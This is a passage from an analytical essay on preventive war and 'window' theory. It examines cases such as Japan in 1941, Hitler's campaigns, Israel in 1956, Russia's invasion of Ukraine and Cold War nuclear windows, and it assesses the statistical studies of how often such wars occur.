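This is good evidence, because Japanese leaders made these arguments to each other in secret, before they had decided. Van Evera thinks it implausible that Japan would otherwise have attacked a country with ten times its industrial power, and he is probably right. The order of events also fits the idea that states are most tempted by an opportunity when they expect to be vulnerable after it passes. The European colonies were exposed from the summer of 1940, but Japan went to war over them only after the embargo.

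The United States imposed the oil embargo after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, and Japan might instead have regained the oil by withdrawing from there and from China. Japan's leaders would not consider giving up that much. The oil deadline explains why they attacked in 1941, but they faced that deadline only because they were determined to keep their conquests.

Van Evera suggests that if Japan and the United States had avoided war until the spring of 1942, they might never have fought, because Japan's plan assumed that Germany would win in Europe. Soviet forces began to push the Germans back from Moscow two days before Japanese aircraft attacked Pearl Harbor. With a few more months, Japan might have seen that Germany would not win. But Japan would also have had less oil, and it is hard to know whether that would have made its leaders more cautious or more desperate.

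### Germany, 1933–41

Germany spent roughly 50% more on arms than Britain and France over the six years to March 1939, and its lead in annual spending was greatest in 1937–38. Hitler had promised peace while Germany was weak, but on 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland, he told his generals that the moment was more favourable than it would be in two or three years.

Van Evera finds a closing window behind each of Hitler's major campaigns, but each also has another possible explanation:

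| Attack | Advantage that Germany expected to lose | What else could explain the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, September 1939 | Its lead in weapons over Britain and France | Hitler wanted land in the east |
| France and the Low Countries, May 1940 | The same lead, and a Soviet army too weak to attack from behind | Germany was already at war with France |
| Britain, summer 1940 | Britain's army had lost its equipment at Dunkirk | Germany was already at war with Britain |
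| Soviet Union, June 1941 | Stalin's purges had crippled the Soviet officer corps, and the United States had not yet entered the war | Hitler wanted land in the east and the end of communism |
| United States, December 1941 | American shipping was still poorly defended | Hitler thought war with the United States was coming anyway |

Van Evera uses these campaigns to compare window theory with an explanation based on Hitler's ideology. Hitler wanted to destroy Soviet communism and the Jews of Europe, and to take land in the east for German settlers. He regarded the British as racial cousins and hoped for their help, and conquering France was not one of his main goals. According to Van Evera, both explanations predict the attack on the Soviet Union, but only ideology predicts the war against the Jews. Only window theory predicts the campaigns against France, the Low Countries, Britain and the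 United States, so he thinks it is the better explanation overall.

This comparison overstates the case for window theory. Hitler had written that a struggle with France was inevitable and that destroying France made sense as a means of expanding elsewhere. Given those beliefs, he might well have attacked France before turning east, whether or not Germany's advantage was about to fade. In 1940 he argued that unless Germany attacked France first, France would strike Germany during a German–Soviet war. Britain and France had also declared war on Germany in September 1939, so after that he was choosing only when and how to fight them.

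Hitler also partly created Germany's window himself. He rearmed early and fast in order to expand, which gave Germany a temporary lead. A leader who plans a war will usually try to build up an advantage first, and that advantage will start to shrink when rivals respond. Historians will then find a closing window before the war even if the leader planned the war before the window opened.

The window theory is better at explaining when Hitler attacked. Nothing in his ideology required an attack on France in the spring of 1940, but he told his commanders that time was working for Germany's enemies and that the balance might be worse within six months. It seems that ideology gave him his aims and that windows influenced the order in which he pursued them. Van Evera claims a larger role for windows, but even this smaller one matters, because a delay of two or three years would have given Britain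 and France time to catch up.

### Israel, 1956

Israel's attack on Egypt on 29 October 1956 looks like a clear example of preventive war, because it came before the Egyptian army had absorbed the weapons from the Czechoslovak arms deal.

The details of the Sinai war fit the window theory less neatly. Golani (2010), in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7*, writes that Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, already wanted a second war with the Arab states because he thought Israel was losing the deterrence it had gained by winning the first in 1948–49. In the autumn of 1955, Israel was planning to seize the Straits of Tiran, which Egypt had closed to Israeli ships, even though this might have started a war. News of Egypt's arms deal stopped the plan. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told the army that Israel would do nothing that could lead to war until it had an arms deal of its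 own.

So a sudden threat to the balance of power made Israel more careful at first. This fits the idea that a state with no good chance of winning now should look for weapons and allies. Israel found both in France, which signed a secret arms agreement in June 1956 and delivered the first shipment on 24 July. Two days later Egypt nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, and Britain and France began planning an invasion. In October, at a secret meeting in Sèvres, near Paris, Israel agreed to attack first and give Britain and France an excuse to intervene.

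It is uncertain how much Israel feared the Egyptian army. *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* (Laron, 2009) uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that Egypt had serious trouble absorbing the weapons. It also shows that Israeli military intelligence still thought the Egyptian army was no match for Israel's after the arms deal. In March 1957, however, Ben-Gurion claimed in parliament that Egypt had had an enormous superiority in arms and that Israel would have been helpless if it had not struck first (COJS, *March 5, 1957 The Suez Canal War*).

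The two accounts could both be true, since an army that is no match today may become one in two years. But Ben-Gurion claimed an immediate danger, not the future one that a declining state fears. He was also defending a war whose conquests Israel had just given up under American pressure. The intelligence assessments are better evidence, and they suggest that Israel had more time than he claimed. Israel also could not yet fly most of the French jets it had bought, so it could expect to grow stronger.

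The government had other reasons for war. Tal (2009), in *Israel's Road to the 1956 War*, notes that Israeli leaders justified the attack by pointing to eight years of border violence, and that many scholars have accepted this explanation. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) argues that domestic causes mattered as much as foreign ones. Mass immigration had caused a severe economic crisis, and Ben-Gurion, his party's bosses and the army each came to see war as a way to get what they wanted. The window explanation is most convincing about the timing. Israel attacked that October because it had a brief chance to fight alongside Britain and France, even if fear of Egypt's new weapons was only one of several reasons for wanting to attack.

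### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, eight years after annexing Crimea and backing an insurgency in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. In *Putin's Preventive War*, Posen (2025) argues that President Vladimir Putin probably acted to stop Ukraine from joining NATO, the American-led military alliance, while he still could.

Posen, a political scientist at MIT, thinks Ukrainian membership in NATO would have damaged Russia's security because the two countries share a land border of about 2,000 kilometres. He said in an episode of The International Security Podcast (2025) about the article that Russian officers have worried about American precision strikes on their command systems since the Kosovo war of 1999. Bases in Ukraine would bring such weapons closer to Russia, including to some of the radars that warn it of a nuclear attack.

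NATO declared in 2008 that Ukraine would one day be a member but never gave it a Membership Action Plan, the usual programme of preparation. Posen argues that NATO had nonetheless already done, or was doing, practically everything such a plan involves, so admitting Ukraine would have been "an afternoon's work". NATO countries were also training and arming Ukrainian troops, which made a Russian attack harder each year. Posen quotes Avril Haines, then the US director of national intelligence, who believed Putin had noticed this trend.

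In an extract published by Russia Matters (2025), he accepts that a theory of preventive war cannot explain exactly when a war begins. In *Putin's Preventive War*, he says he treats the theory as valid and uses it to make sense of incomplete facts. This is a legitimate way to study a recent war, but it means that his account of the invasion can't count as a test of the theory.

*NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War* (Goldgeier and Taylor, 2025) replies that Ukraine was nowhere near joining NATO. France and Germany blocked the American proposal for a Membership Action Plan in 2008, and no later American president pushed for membership. Shortly before the invasion, German chancellor Olaf Scholz told Putin that Ukraine would not join in the next thirty years. By 2014 the United States had withdrawn 80 per cent of its troops from Europe, and Russia had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter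 an attack.

In their view, Putin wanted to control Ukraine because he did not accept that it was a separate nation. He told President George W. Bush in 2008 that it was "not even a state", and in 2021 he published a 5,000-word article on the historical unity of Russians and Ukrainians. Since the invasion, Russia has imposed its language and school curriculum on occupied areas. Putin also reportedly rejected peace proposals in 2022 and 2025 that would have kept Ukraine out of NATO.

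The rejected proposals are weaker evidence than they seem, because Russia might not have trusted a promise that Ukraine would stay neutral. But Russia also demanded official status for the Russian language, a ban on nationalist parties and protection for the branch of the Orthodox Church linked to Moscow. It is difficult to see how these demands would protect Russia from NATO. *Plan Z* compares the two explanations on four points where their predictions differ and concludes that the evidence on each is hard to reconcile with a war fought mainly for security.

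Posen's best argument against the imperial explanation is that a determined imperialist would have conquered Ukraine in 2014, when the Ukrainian army was very weak, and Russia did not. But a government worried about NATO should have attacked then too, since NATO had promised Ukraine membership six years earlier and the country was never going to be easier to defeat. Goldgeier and Taylor explain Russia's restraint better. They argue that Putin still hoped to control Ukraine without a full-scale war. He expected the Minsk peace agreements to give him influence over its government, and he went to full-scale war once these methods had failed.

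Goldgeier, Taylor and Posen continued the argument in *Correspondence*, a 2026 exchange of letters. Goldgeier and Taylor wrote that NATO had offered Ukraine forms of cooperation as a substitute for membership. Posen answered that Russia had reason to worry because NATO had publicly described itself as the strongest alliance in history and promised to keep its door open to new members. He also accepted that the war probably had several causes.

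Both sides describe a closing window. Goldgeier and Taylor write that Putin attacked because he believed Russia would "lose" Ukraine if he did not act soon. They disagree with Posen about whether he feared losing security or control. On the present evidence, control looks like the more important motive, but the growing strength of Ukraine's army would have given him a reason to hurry in either case. Russia had helped to create this pressure, because most Ukrainians did not support joining NATO until after Russia attacked them in 2014.

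### How often preventive war succeeds

Van Evera thinks many preventive wars, and perhaps most, were disasters for the states that started them. Of the thirteen he judges by their results, he counts three as successes.

The figure depends heavily on how one defines success. *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory* (Reiter 2010) notes that researchers usually ask which side had better achieved its military goals when the fighting ended. By that standard, Israel won in 1956, and Germany won its campaigns against Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. Changing these three verdicts raises the total to six successes out of thirteen. Judging by long-term results instead, some critics would count Israel's 1967 war, one of Van Evera's three successes, as a failure because of the problems that followed from occupying Arab territory, which would leave two successes.

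Israel's 1956 war shows how hard these judgements are. Israel conquered the Sinai peninsula within days but had to leave by March 1957, and Egypt's president, Nasser, emerged more powerful and with stronger Soviet support. But Israel also destroyed or captured much of Egypt's equipment, gained an American guarantee of free passage for its ships in the Gulf of Aqaba, and did not fight Egypt again for ten years. A declining state that mainly wanted time might consider that a success. Golani counts Israel as a significant beneficiary of the war.

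If Russia's aim was to keep NATO away, the early results were poor. In 2022 the alliance invited Finland and Sweden to join, and *Orthodoxy, Empire, and Security* reports that it also decided to expand its rapid deployment force from 40,000 troops to 300,000. Finland joined in 2023, adding another NATO country on Russia's border.

Even an agreed success rate would not show whether preventive war is a worse choice than peace, because a declining state expects to lose something if it waits. Each war has to be compared with what would have happened without it. Peace was fairly clearly the better choice for Japan in 1941, since giving up its conquests would have harmed it far less than defeat and occupation did. The better choice for Israel is much less clear. The thirteen wars are also unlikely to be typical, because a state with overwhelming superiority can often get what it wants by threatening,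 as Germany did in the Bosnian crisis of 1909, and a list of wars leaves out those successes.

### Reasons and justifications

Van Evera thinks that about ten wars, from the war between Athens and Sparta to Israel's attack in 1956, would not have happened without a window. Not all of them involved a decision for preventive war. He includes the Anglo-French war of 1756, the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939 and the fighting between China and the United States in 1950 because he thinks windows cut diplomacy short. His total therefore combines several ways windows might cause war, and each case rests on a judgement about what would have happened without the window.

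The Japanese records make it very hard to argue that leaders never take such calculations seriously. But judging how dangerous windows are also requires knowing what leaders said in crises that ended without war. Suppose leaders spoke of a closing window before eight wars out of ten. If they also did so in 80 out of 100 crises that ended peacefully, such talk would not help an observer predict war. If they did so in only ten of the peaceful crises, it would be a serious warning.

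Leaders who say a window is closing may not mean it. "Now or never" is a useful argument for anyone who already wants a war, because it makes delay look irresponsible and leaves opponents little time to object. Private statements made before the decision are better evidence than public ones made afterwards, so what Japanese leaders said in their meetings deserves more trust than Ben-Gurion's speech. But private statements can also mislead. When Hitler spoke privately in August 1939, he was trying to win over generals who doubted that Germany was ready, some of whom had plotted to prevent a war the year before.

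Even if the closing window was only Hitler's justification for a war he wanted anyway, it may have helped cause the war by persuading people who could have stopped him. Van Evera thinks that without the argument that time was running out, Hitler's generals might have plotted against him again in 1939.

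## Windows that states did not use

A list of wars leaves out the windows that closed without a war. Richard Ned Lebow took up this problem in 1984 because many Americans assumed that the Soviet Union would exploit a temporary advantage in nuclear missiles during the Cold War. In *Windows of opportunity*, he asked whether states behave that way.

### The missile scare of 1979–83

The United States kept 1,054 long-range missiles in underground silos. During the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed missiles that carried several warheads each, and its 308 largest, the SS-18s, could together carry about 3,000 warheads. American analysts assumed that destroying a silo would take two warheads, so roughly 2,100 would be enough to destroy every silo.

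After such an attack, a president would still have had bombers and submarines. But the submarines' missiles were too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, and the bombers would have taken hours to arrive. His quickest reply would have been to attack Soviet cities, knowing that American cities would be next. Few people thought a Soviet attack was likely. The greater worry was that Soviet leaders would take more risks in a crisis if both sides could foresee this outcome.

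According to an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, this fear was part of a wider Western view that the Soviet Union was also ahead in conventional forces in Europe and in nearly all shorter-range nuclear weapons. In his 1980 presidential campaign, Ronald Reagan promised to close the window. The proposed remedy was a new missile, the MX, but his administration could not find an acceptable way to hide or move it.

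The American fear that a Soviet first strike could destroy the country's missile silos ended without an attack. In April 1983 a commission led by Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting 100 new MX missiles in existing silos, even though these were thought to be vulnerable. It argued that the Soviet Union could not destroy both the silos and the bombers. An attack timed to hit both at once would give the bombers enough warning to take off, and an attack that hit the bomber bases first would give the missile crews warning. The submarines at sea would survive either way. The silos were no safer than before, but the commission had persuaded much of Washington to judge the three forces together.

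The danger to the silos was also smaller than it had looked. Podvig found from Soviet documents that American intelligence had substantially overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles. He concluded that the Soviet force could never have carried out a successful first strike and that Soviet leaders had probably never tried to acquire that ability.

Soviet restraint in these years is poor evidence that states pass up windows, because Soviet leaders had no window and apparently did not think they had one. The episode is better evidence that a government can believe it is temporarily vulnerable when its rival sees no opportunity.

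### The atomic monopoly

The United States had a much larger advantage between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It did not attack the Soviet Union or seriously try to stop its bomb programme by force.

One reason is that the monopoly was less useful than it sounds. The United States had 13 bombs in the middle of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and American planners expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe while the bombing was still going on. The United States also had little reason to hurry, because it expected to keep the monopoly for years. In July 1949, the month before the first Soviet test, the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

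Some Americans argued for preventive war after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disavowed the speech. The following month, the air force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

By then the government had considered and rejected the idea in NSC-68, a secret policy study of April 1950. NSC-68 argued that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It added that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

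### A Soviet window, then an American one

NSC-68 and the Korean War led to what Van Evera calls the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. By the end of 1950, as *Confronting Another Axis* (2024) recounts, the United States had declared a national emergency and tripled its defence budget. Most of the money took another year or more to spend:

| Year | US defence spending | Share of national output |
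|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $13.1 billion | 4.6% |
| 1951 | $22.5 billion | 6.9% |
| 1952 | $44.0 billion | 12.7% |
| 1954 | $46.6 billion | 12.8% |
| 1955–58 (average) | $41.9 billion | 9.8% |

The delay gave the Soviet Union a window first. General Omar Bradley, the most senior American officer, thought the United States might have lost a global war that began in November 1950, and it was obvious that the country would soon be much stronger. In March 1951 the CIA circulated an estimate of how likely the Soviet bloc was to invade Yugoslavia that year. The bloc invaded neither Yugoslavia nor Western Europe.

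Stalin seems to have noticed the window. In October 1950, while urging Mao to enter the Korean War, he wrote that if a big war was inevitable, it would be better to fight it now than in a few years, when Japan would have recovered as an American ally. He was trying to persuade Mao to fight, so the letter may not show what he believed. But it suggests he was willing to exploit the window with Chinese soldiers, though not with his own.

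By 1952 the advantage had passed to the United States, which expected to lose it again as the Soviet Union built more bombs. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials in these years advised caution while they thought the country was weak and gaining strength. When they thought its strength had peaked, they advised tougher policies and considered preventive war.

In 1950–51, the United States planned only a mild response if the Soviet Union attacked West Berlin or cut the roads to it. From 1952 it planned to test a blockade with troops and to fight a general war if Berlin was attacked. In February 1951 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, opposed a general advance in Korea because the country was "not yet ready to risk general war", but the United States began to loosen its restraint there that August. In 1950 the American military also opposed fighting China if it intervened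 in Indochina, where France was at war with a communist movement, but by 1952 the plan was to respond to such an intervention by attacking China itself.

In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment we could designate". He did not pursue the idea. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who seriously proposed a preventive war, and a policy paper he approved the following January formally rejected it.

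Van Evera accepts that preventive war, the main outcome his theory predicts, did not happen. He explains that Americans expected to fall only to parity and did not fear for their sovereignty afterwards. This explanation is sound but incomplete. A Soviet Union with hydrogen bombs could not occupy the United States, but it could destroy American cities, and this was the future that troubled Eisenhower. A concept of a window of vulnerability that excludes this prospect is too narrow for the nuclear age, but including it makes the theory's failure in this case harder to explain.

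Trachtenberg's finding is impressive because the same pattern appears in several regions and in the advice of different officials. But much of the new toughness was in plans for how the United States would respond if its opponents acted first. American leaders were more careful in their actual decisions. They signed an armistice in Korea in July 1953. In the spring of 1954, close to the peak of American superiority, Eisenhower declined to send aircraft to save the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina.

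### Britain and France in the 1930s

France and Britain could have stopped German rearmament fairly easily in 1933 or 1934, when they were still much stronger. The Nazi propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, later said that France ought to have done so, and that Germany "got through the danger zone" by keeping its opponents guessing about its aims. In March 1936 German troops entered the Rhineland, a border region that the treaties of 1919 and 1925 required Germany to keep demilitarised. France would not act without Britain, which did not want to.

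In a 2007 article, Levy and the political scientist Norrin Ripsman argue that by the mid-1930s the British expected Germany's lead to be temporary, and that this expectation, rather than wishful thinking about Hitler, was the critical reason for appeasement. Britain had started to rearm late, but it could draw on the empire's resources and hope to be in a better position by the end of the decade. If Levy and Ripsman are right, Britain was buying time, which is what a rising state should do under the window theory.

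The bargaining model supports this reasoning only if the decline is short. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning falls permanently from 0.6 to 0.3, so war now is worth 5 to it and the best peace only 2.8. Suppose instead that its chance returns to 0.6 after a single bad year. It could take the whole prize this year, give up everything next year and then bargain from its old strength. That is worth 1 + 0 + (0.81 × 5), or about 5.05, so waiting is slightly better than fighting.

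But in the bad year the rival has a closing window of its own. War would then be worth 6 to the rival. Peace would be worth 1 + (0.9 × 5), or 5.5, because the rival would get the whole prize for one year but bargain from a weaker position afterwards. The rival therefore attacks. If the declining state foresees the attack, waiting is again worth only 2.8 to it, and it should fight at once. Expecting to recover is a good reason to wait only if the rival is unlikely to strike first.

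Germany's attacks of 1939 and 1940 were roughly what this version of the model predicts. The British government judged the military trend sensibly but was much less realistic about what Hitler would do before the trend reversed. The explanation also fits 1936–38 better than 1933–34, when the Allies still had a lead they could have used.

Another reason for doing nothing was that a war might not have solved the problem. The political scientist Scott Silverstone, whose work Levy summarises, argues that British leaders in 1936 feared that military action would leave an unstable settlement that few people would regard as legitimate. France had already tried force by occupying the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, in 1923, and had gained little that lasted.

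### The forecasts about Taiwan

Taiwan is a current case whose outcome is not yet known. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific region, told a Senate committee that China might try to take Taiwan within six years. In February 2023 the CIA's director, William Burns, said that President Xi Jinping had ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean he had decided to invade. People often merged these statements into a prediction that China would invade by 2027. As of early October 2026, more than a year before the end of 2027, China had not invaded.

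If China expects to be stronger still in 2032, having its army ready by 2027 gives it little reason to hurry. The argument that its window is closing needs a reason to expect its power to decline relative to its rivals'. The political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley offered one in their 2022 book *Danger Zone*. They think China is near its peak, because its economy is slowing and its population is ageing while its rivals rearm. They therefore expect it to be most tempted to attack in the 2020s.

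This would put China in something like Germany's position in 1914, provided that its leaders see their future the same way. Xi has said publicly that time and momentum are on China's side. A privately worried leader might well say the same, but his words are no evidence of a preventive motive. If 2027 passes peacefully, that will count against the forecasts, but it will count against window theory only if evidence emerges that Chinese leaders believed their best chance was slipping away.

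### What held leaders back

Expected losses mattered in all these cases, but they do not distinguish these governments very well from those that attacked. British officials estimated in 1937 that German bombing could kill 600,000 people in two months, and American planners in the late 1940s expected to lose much of Western Europe. But the younger Moltke also expected a long and terrible war, and Japan attacked a country with ten times its industrial power.

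The belief that war was coming anyway better distinguishes the states that attacked from those that did not. Moltke thought war was unavoidable, Tojo expected the Americans to attack once they were stronger, and Levy notes that Israeli leaders in 1956 thought a second war with the Arab states was inevitable. British leaders in the 1930s still hoped to satisfy Germany, and American policy after 1947 rested on the idea that the Soviet system would mellow or decay if the West contained it for long enough.

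This is the most convincing of the restraints, but people who dread a war may persuade themselves that it will never come, just as people who want one may decide that it is inevitable. Eisenhower's question in 1953 is useful here because he took the danger seriously and still chose to wait.

Levy reports Dale Copeland's argument that preventive war is more likely when two great powers dominate the system, because a declining state has few strong allies to turn to and no third power is waiting to exploit its losses. By that reasoning, the early Cold War should have been especially dangerous.

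America's allies may have made it less willing to attack the Soviet Union. They were within reach of the Soviet army and would have suffered first. When President Truman said in November 1950 that the United States was considering using atomic bombs in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to object. France was also unwilling to act against Germany in 1936 without Britain, which preferred peace. By contrast, Germany in 1914 and Israel in 1956 had allies who wanted to fight.

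It is hard to tell how much moral objections mattered, since leaders usually had practical objections as well. The drafters of NSC-68 gave both in the same document. In the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy compared a surprise air attack to Pearl Harbor, but the air force also could not promise to destroy all the missiles. Moral arguments can also favour attacking, as when Eisenhower asked whether duty to future generations might require starting a war. Moral objections probably made it easier to reject a plan that already looked doubtful, but none of these cases shows a government giving up, on principle alone, an attack it expected to succeed with few losses.

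### Democracies and plans for a quick victory

Schweller argues in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that declining democracies respond to a rising power with measures short of preventive war, such as concessions, defensive alliances or rearmament. Britain in the 1930s and the United States after 1945 responded in these ways. Stanley Baldwin, the British prime minister, later told parliament that he could not have asked voters for more arms in 1935 without losing the election, so a preventive war would presumably have been politically impossible.

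Levy suggests that elections may also matter because the leader who starts a war suffers the political damage from it, while the harm from waiting falls mostly on a successor. He also cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after losing a war. This reasoning explains delay fairly well, though it applies to any leader who worries more about the next few years than the next twenty.

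He nonetheless disputed Schweller's claim in a 2008 article. American leaders justified the wars against Iraq in 1991 and especially 2003 largely by the fear that it would acquire nuclear weapons. Iraq was far weaker than the United States, so neither war is a counterexample to the narrower claim about opponents of comparable strength.

A bigger problem for that narrower claim is that autocracies have also let windows pass. Germany did not go to war in 1905, when Russia was helpless. Schweller himself mentions that Napoleon III's France stood aside in 1866 while Prussia defeated Austria and began to unite Germany. Stalin did not attack in 1950–51. If autocracies also usually wait, there is less need to explain British and American restraint by their democratic institutions.

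Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous*, looks for the explanation in military planning. A *manoeuvre strategy* aims to defeat an army quickly by getting behind it and paralysing its command, while an *attrition strategy* wears the enemy down in a series of frontal battles. A state with a manoeuvre strategy can hope to win now with few losses, but expects to lose that chance as its rival's army grows and fills the gaps in its defences. The strategy also depends on surprise, so the state cannot reveal it in negotiations, and the rival may underestimate the danger and offer too little.

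Lee tested this on twelve shifts in economic power between great powers from 1860 to 1945, which he chose without regard to whether they ended in war. The pattern is striking:

| Declining state's strategy | Cases | Declining state started a war | Rising state started a war | No war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Britain and France belong in the second row for the 1930s. They had no plan for beating Germany quickly, and Germany attacked them (or their allies) after it had grown stronger. Austria-Hungary in 1914 is the only declining state to start a war without a plan for quick victory. The two peaceful cases are Britain's decline relative to the United States before 1914 and Russia's decline relative to Germany in 1870–90.

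The twelve cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because ten of them ended in one of four wars, if the fighting in Europe and the Pacific from 1939 counts as one war. Governments may also develop plans for attacking because they already want to attack. Lee replies that every state would like a quick victory, so those without a plan must have been unable to devise one. This is reasonable for an army that already expects to take the offensive. It is less persuasive for France after 1919, which was mainly preparing to defend its border and had little reason to work out how to invade Germany.

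Lee leaves out the period after 1945 because nuclear weapons may change the argument. His explanation fits the years of the American nuclear monopoly well, since bombing alone could not defeat the Soviet army. It fits less well by March 1954, when the Strategic Air Command was describing a plan to devastate the Soviet Union within hours using 735 bombers. The United States did not attack, even though it had something close to a plan for quick victory.

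### Does risking a war count?

Defenders of window theory can answer that a state may use its window without starting a war. Van Evera's theory predicts dangerous diplomacy as well as deliberate attack. In 1953 a group of advisers told Eisenhower that time had been working against the United States. They recommended "a forward and aggressive political strategy in all fields", and admitted that it carried a substantial risk of general war. The following June the joint chiefs of staff wanted to press American demands while the country still had atomic superiority. On this view the window of 1952–54 did make war more likely, and it was lucky that none broke out.

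It is fair to count risky policies as well as wars, because a policy with a one-in-ten chance of causing war is dangerous even though it usually ends peacefully. But this also makes the theory harder to refute, because a state with a closing window will nearly always do something that looks bold in retrospect, and strong states are often bold anyway. The fair test is whether a state takes more risks than it did when its lead looked secure.

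American plans and advice pass this test, but Eisenhower's actions pass it much less clearly. British policy in the 1930s fails it. As Germany caught up, Britain took fewer risks. It signed a naval agreement in 1935 that allowed Germany to build a larger fleet, then accepted the occupation of the Rhineland. Ripsman and Levy can explain this caution in 1936, because a government that expects to recover has reason to delay. But to predict whether leaders will hurry or wait, a forecaster would then have to know how long they expect a disadvantage to last, as well as how large it is.

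## What statistical studies find

Most counts in this field cover only wars, so they cannot measure how often windows lead to war.

### What a count needs to include

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a researcher could follow 1,000 pairs of rival states for ten years each and knew which pairs had a large window:

| Invented cases | Pairs | Wars | Share that ended in war |
|---|---|---|---|
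| Large window | 200 | 8 | 4% |
| No large window | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |

War was 16 times as common with a window as without one, and eight of the ten wars began during a window. But only 4 per cent of windows ended in war, so a window alone is a poor basis for predicting one. A study that looked only at wars would miss the other 96 per cent of windows.

A list of wars can't show that last figure. If 800 of the pairs had a window instead of 200, the same ten wars would mean that 1 per cent of pairs went to war in both groups, those with a window and those without. Windows would then make no difference, but the historian's list would be the same.

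Van Evera cites the usual rule that a theory of war must be tested against cases of peace as well, but writes that he has never found it useful. His survey of thirty wars therefore does not show how many windows passed without war.

Statistical studies also need to measure the shift in power that leaders expected, but figures for output or army size show only the shift that took place. *Commitment Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes the common shortcut of using the actual shift instead. For pairs of states in each year, it tests whether later changes in the balance of power are associated with more militarised disputes, which include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Later changes are a good guide to expectations only if leaders foresaw them.

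War also changes the balance of power, so a decline that follows a war may have been caused by it. Germany was much weaker in 1919 than in 1914, but expecting to lose was not why its leaders went to war. A successful preventive war distorts the figures in the opposite way, by preventing the decline the attacker feared.

Unlikely shifts are especially easy to miss. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival will acquire a weapon that would cut the government's chance of winning a war by 60 percentage points. Its expected loss is three points, but in 19 cases out of 20 the records will show no shift.

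The cases without a window also have to be comparable to the cases with one. Most pairs of states, such as Paraguay and Mongolia, have no quarrel and no practical way to fight each other. If a study compares such pairs with rivals that have a window, it may attribute to the window attacks that the rivalry caused.

### Counts of preventive and preemptive wars

*The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* (Lindley 2006) examines how often states had fought preventive wars before the United States adopted preventive war as official policy in 2002. Lindley used existing databases to identify who attacked in each of the 79 major interstate wars from 1816 to 1997 and which side was *revisionist*, meaning it wanted to overturn the status quo. He reasoned that a state content with the status quo will attack a revisionist only out of fear.

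| Attacker | Target | Wars | Preemptive or preventive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist | Content | 53 | No |
| Content | Revisionist | 15 | Yes |
| Revisionist | Revisionist | 9 | Possibly |
| Content | Content | 2 | Probably |

The fifteen clear cases make up 19 per cent of the wars, and adding all eleven doubtful ones brings the share to 33 per cent. To narrow this range, Lindley compared the attackers' strength. In the fifteen clear cases the attacker had on average 45 per cent of the two sides' combined power, while revisionists that attacked contented states had 70 per cent. The attackers in the doubtful wars were mostly weak too, so he judged that about eight belonged with the fifteen, which gave him a best estimate of 29 per cent.

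The comparison of strength fits preventive war badly. Levy expected weak states to start few preventive wars, and attackers with less than half of the combined power look more like states fighting preemptive wars because they expected to be attacked at any moment. Lindley could not separate the two kinds of war because the databases contain no information on how imminent the threat was.

Lindley's rule also fails to count attackers who were both ambitious and afraid. Japan in 1941 wanted an empire and expected to run out of oil, but under this rule a revisionist state that attacks a contented one is never acting preventively. Conversely, the rule classifies the American war in Vietnam as preemptive or preventive. Lindley admits that many analysts would hesitate to call it that, but he changed none of the codings, to avoid suspicion that he had arranged the result.

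Counting only the clear cases, he found that the share roughly doubled, from 15 per cent of wars in 1816–1900 to 30 per cent in 1946–97. With so few cases, this increase could easily be due to chance. He also points out that even a large share of wars may be a small number, since his figures amount to 15 to 23 such wars in about 180 years.

Dan Reiter's often-cited count is much lower, but it covers preemptive wars rather than wars that states fight because they expect to decline. In a 1995 article, he found that only three of the 67 wars since 1815, less than 5 per cent, were preemptive: the First World War, the fighting between China and the United States in Korea, and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

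Van Evera replied that he and Reiter disagree partly about history and partly about definitions. He thinks Russia mobilised preemptively in 1914 and France probably did in 1870, but Reiter rejects both claims. Reiter's list also excludes attacks on neutral countries by states already at war, such as Germany's invasion of Norway in 1940, which Hitler ordered largely to get there before the British. Van Evera accepts that this definition is reasonable but thinks it no better than his own.

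He also questions whether a cause is unimportant because it is rare. One of Reiter's three wars was the First World War, and a count gives it the same weight as a border war that killed a thousand people. He counts seven major wars since 1740 to which first-move advantages plausibly contributed. But he agrees with the sceptics that one famous version of the danger, in which a state attacks because it thinks its rival is afraid of being attacked, hardly ever occurs. He found only one weak case of it.

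### Why states started wars

Lebow, who wrote the sceptical 1984 article on windows, later studied what attackers had wanted. His *The Past and Future of War* (2010) examines wars from 1648 to 2008 that caused at least a thousand deaths and involved at least one rising, great or dominant power. He counted 94 such wars (93 in one passage) and assigned 107 motives to the states that started them, since some states had more than one.

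He found that *standing*, a state's rank in the eyes of others, was a motive in 62 wars and made up 58 per cent of all motives. Security was second with 19, or 18 per cent. Revenge accounted for 11, material interest for 8 and other motives for 7.

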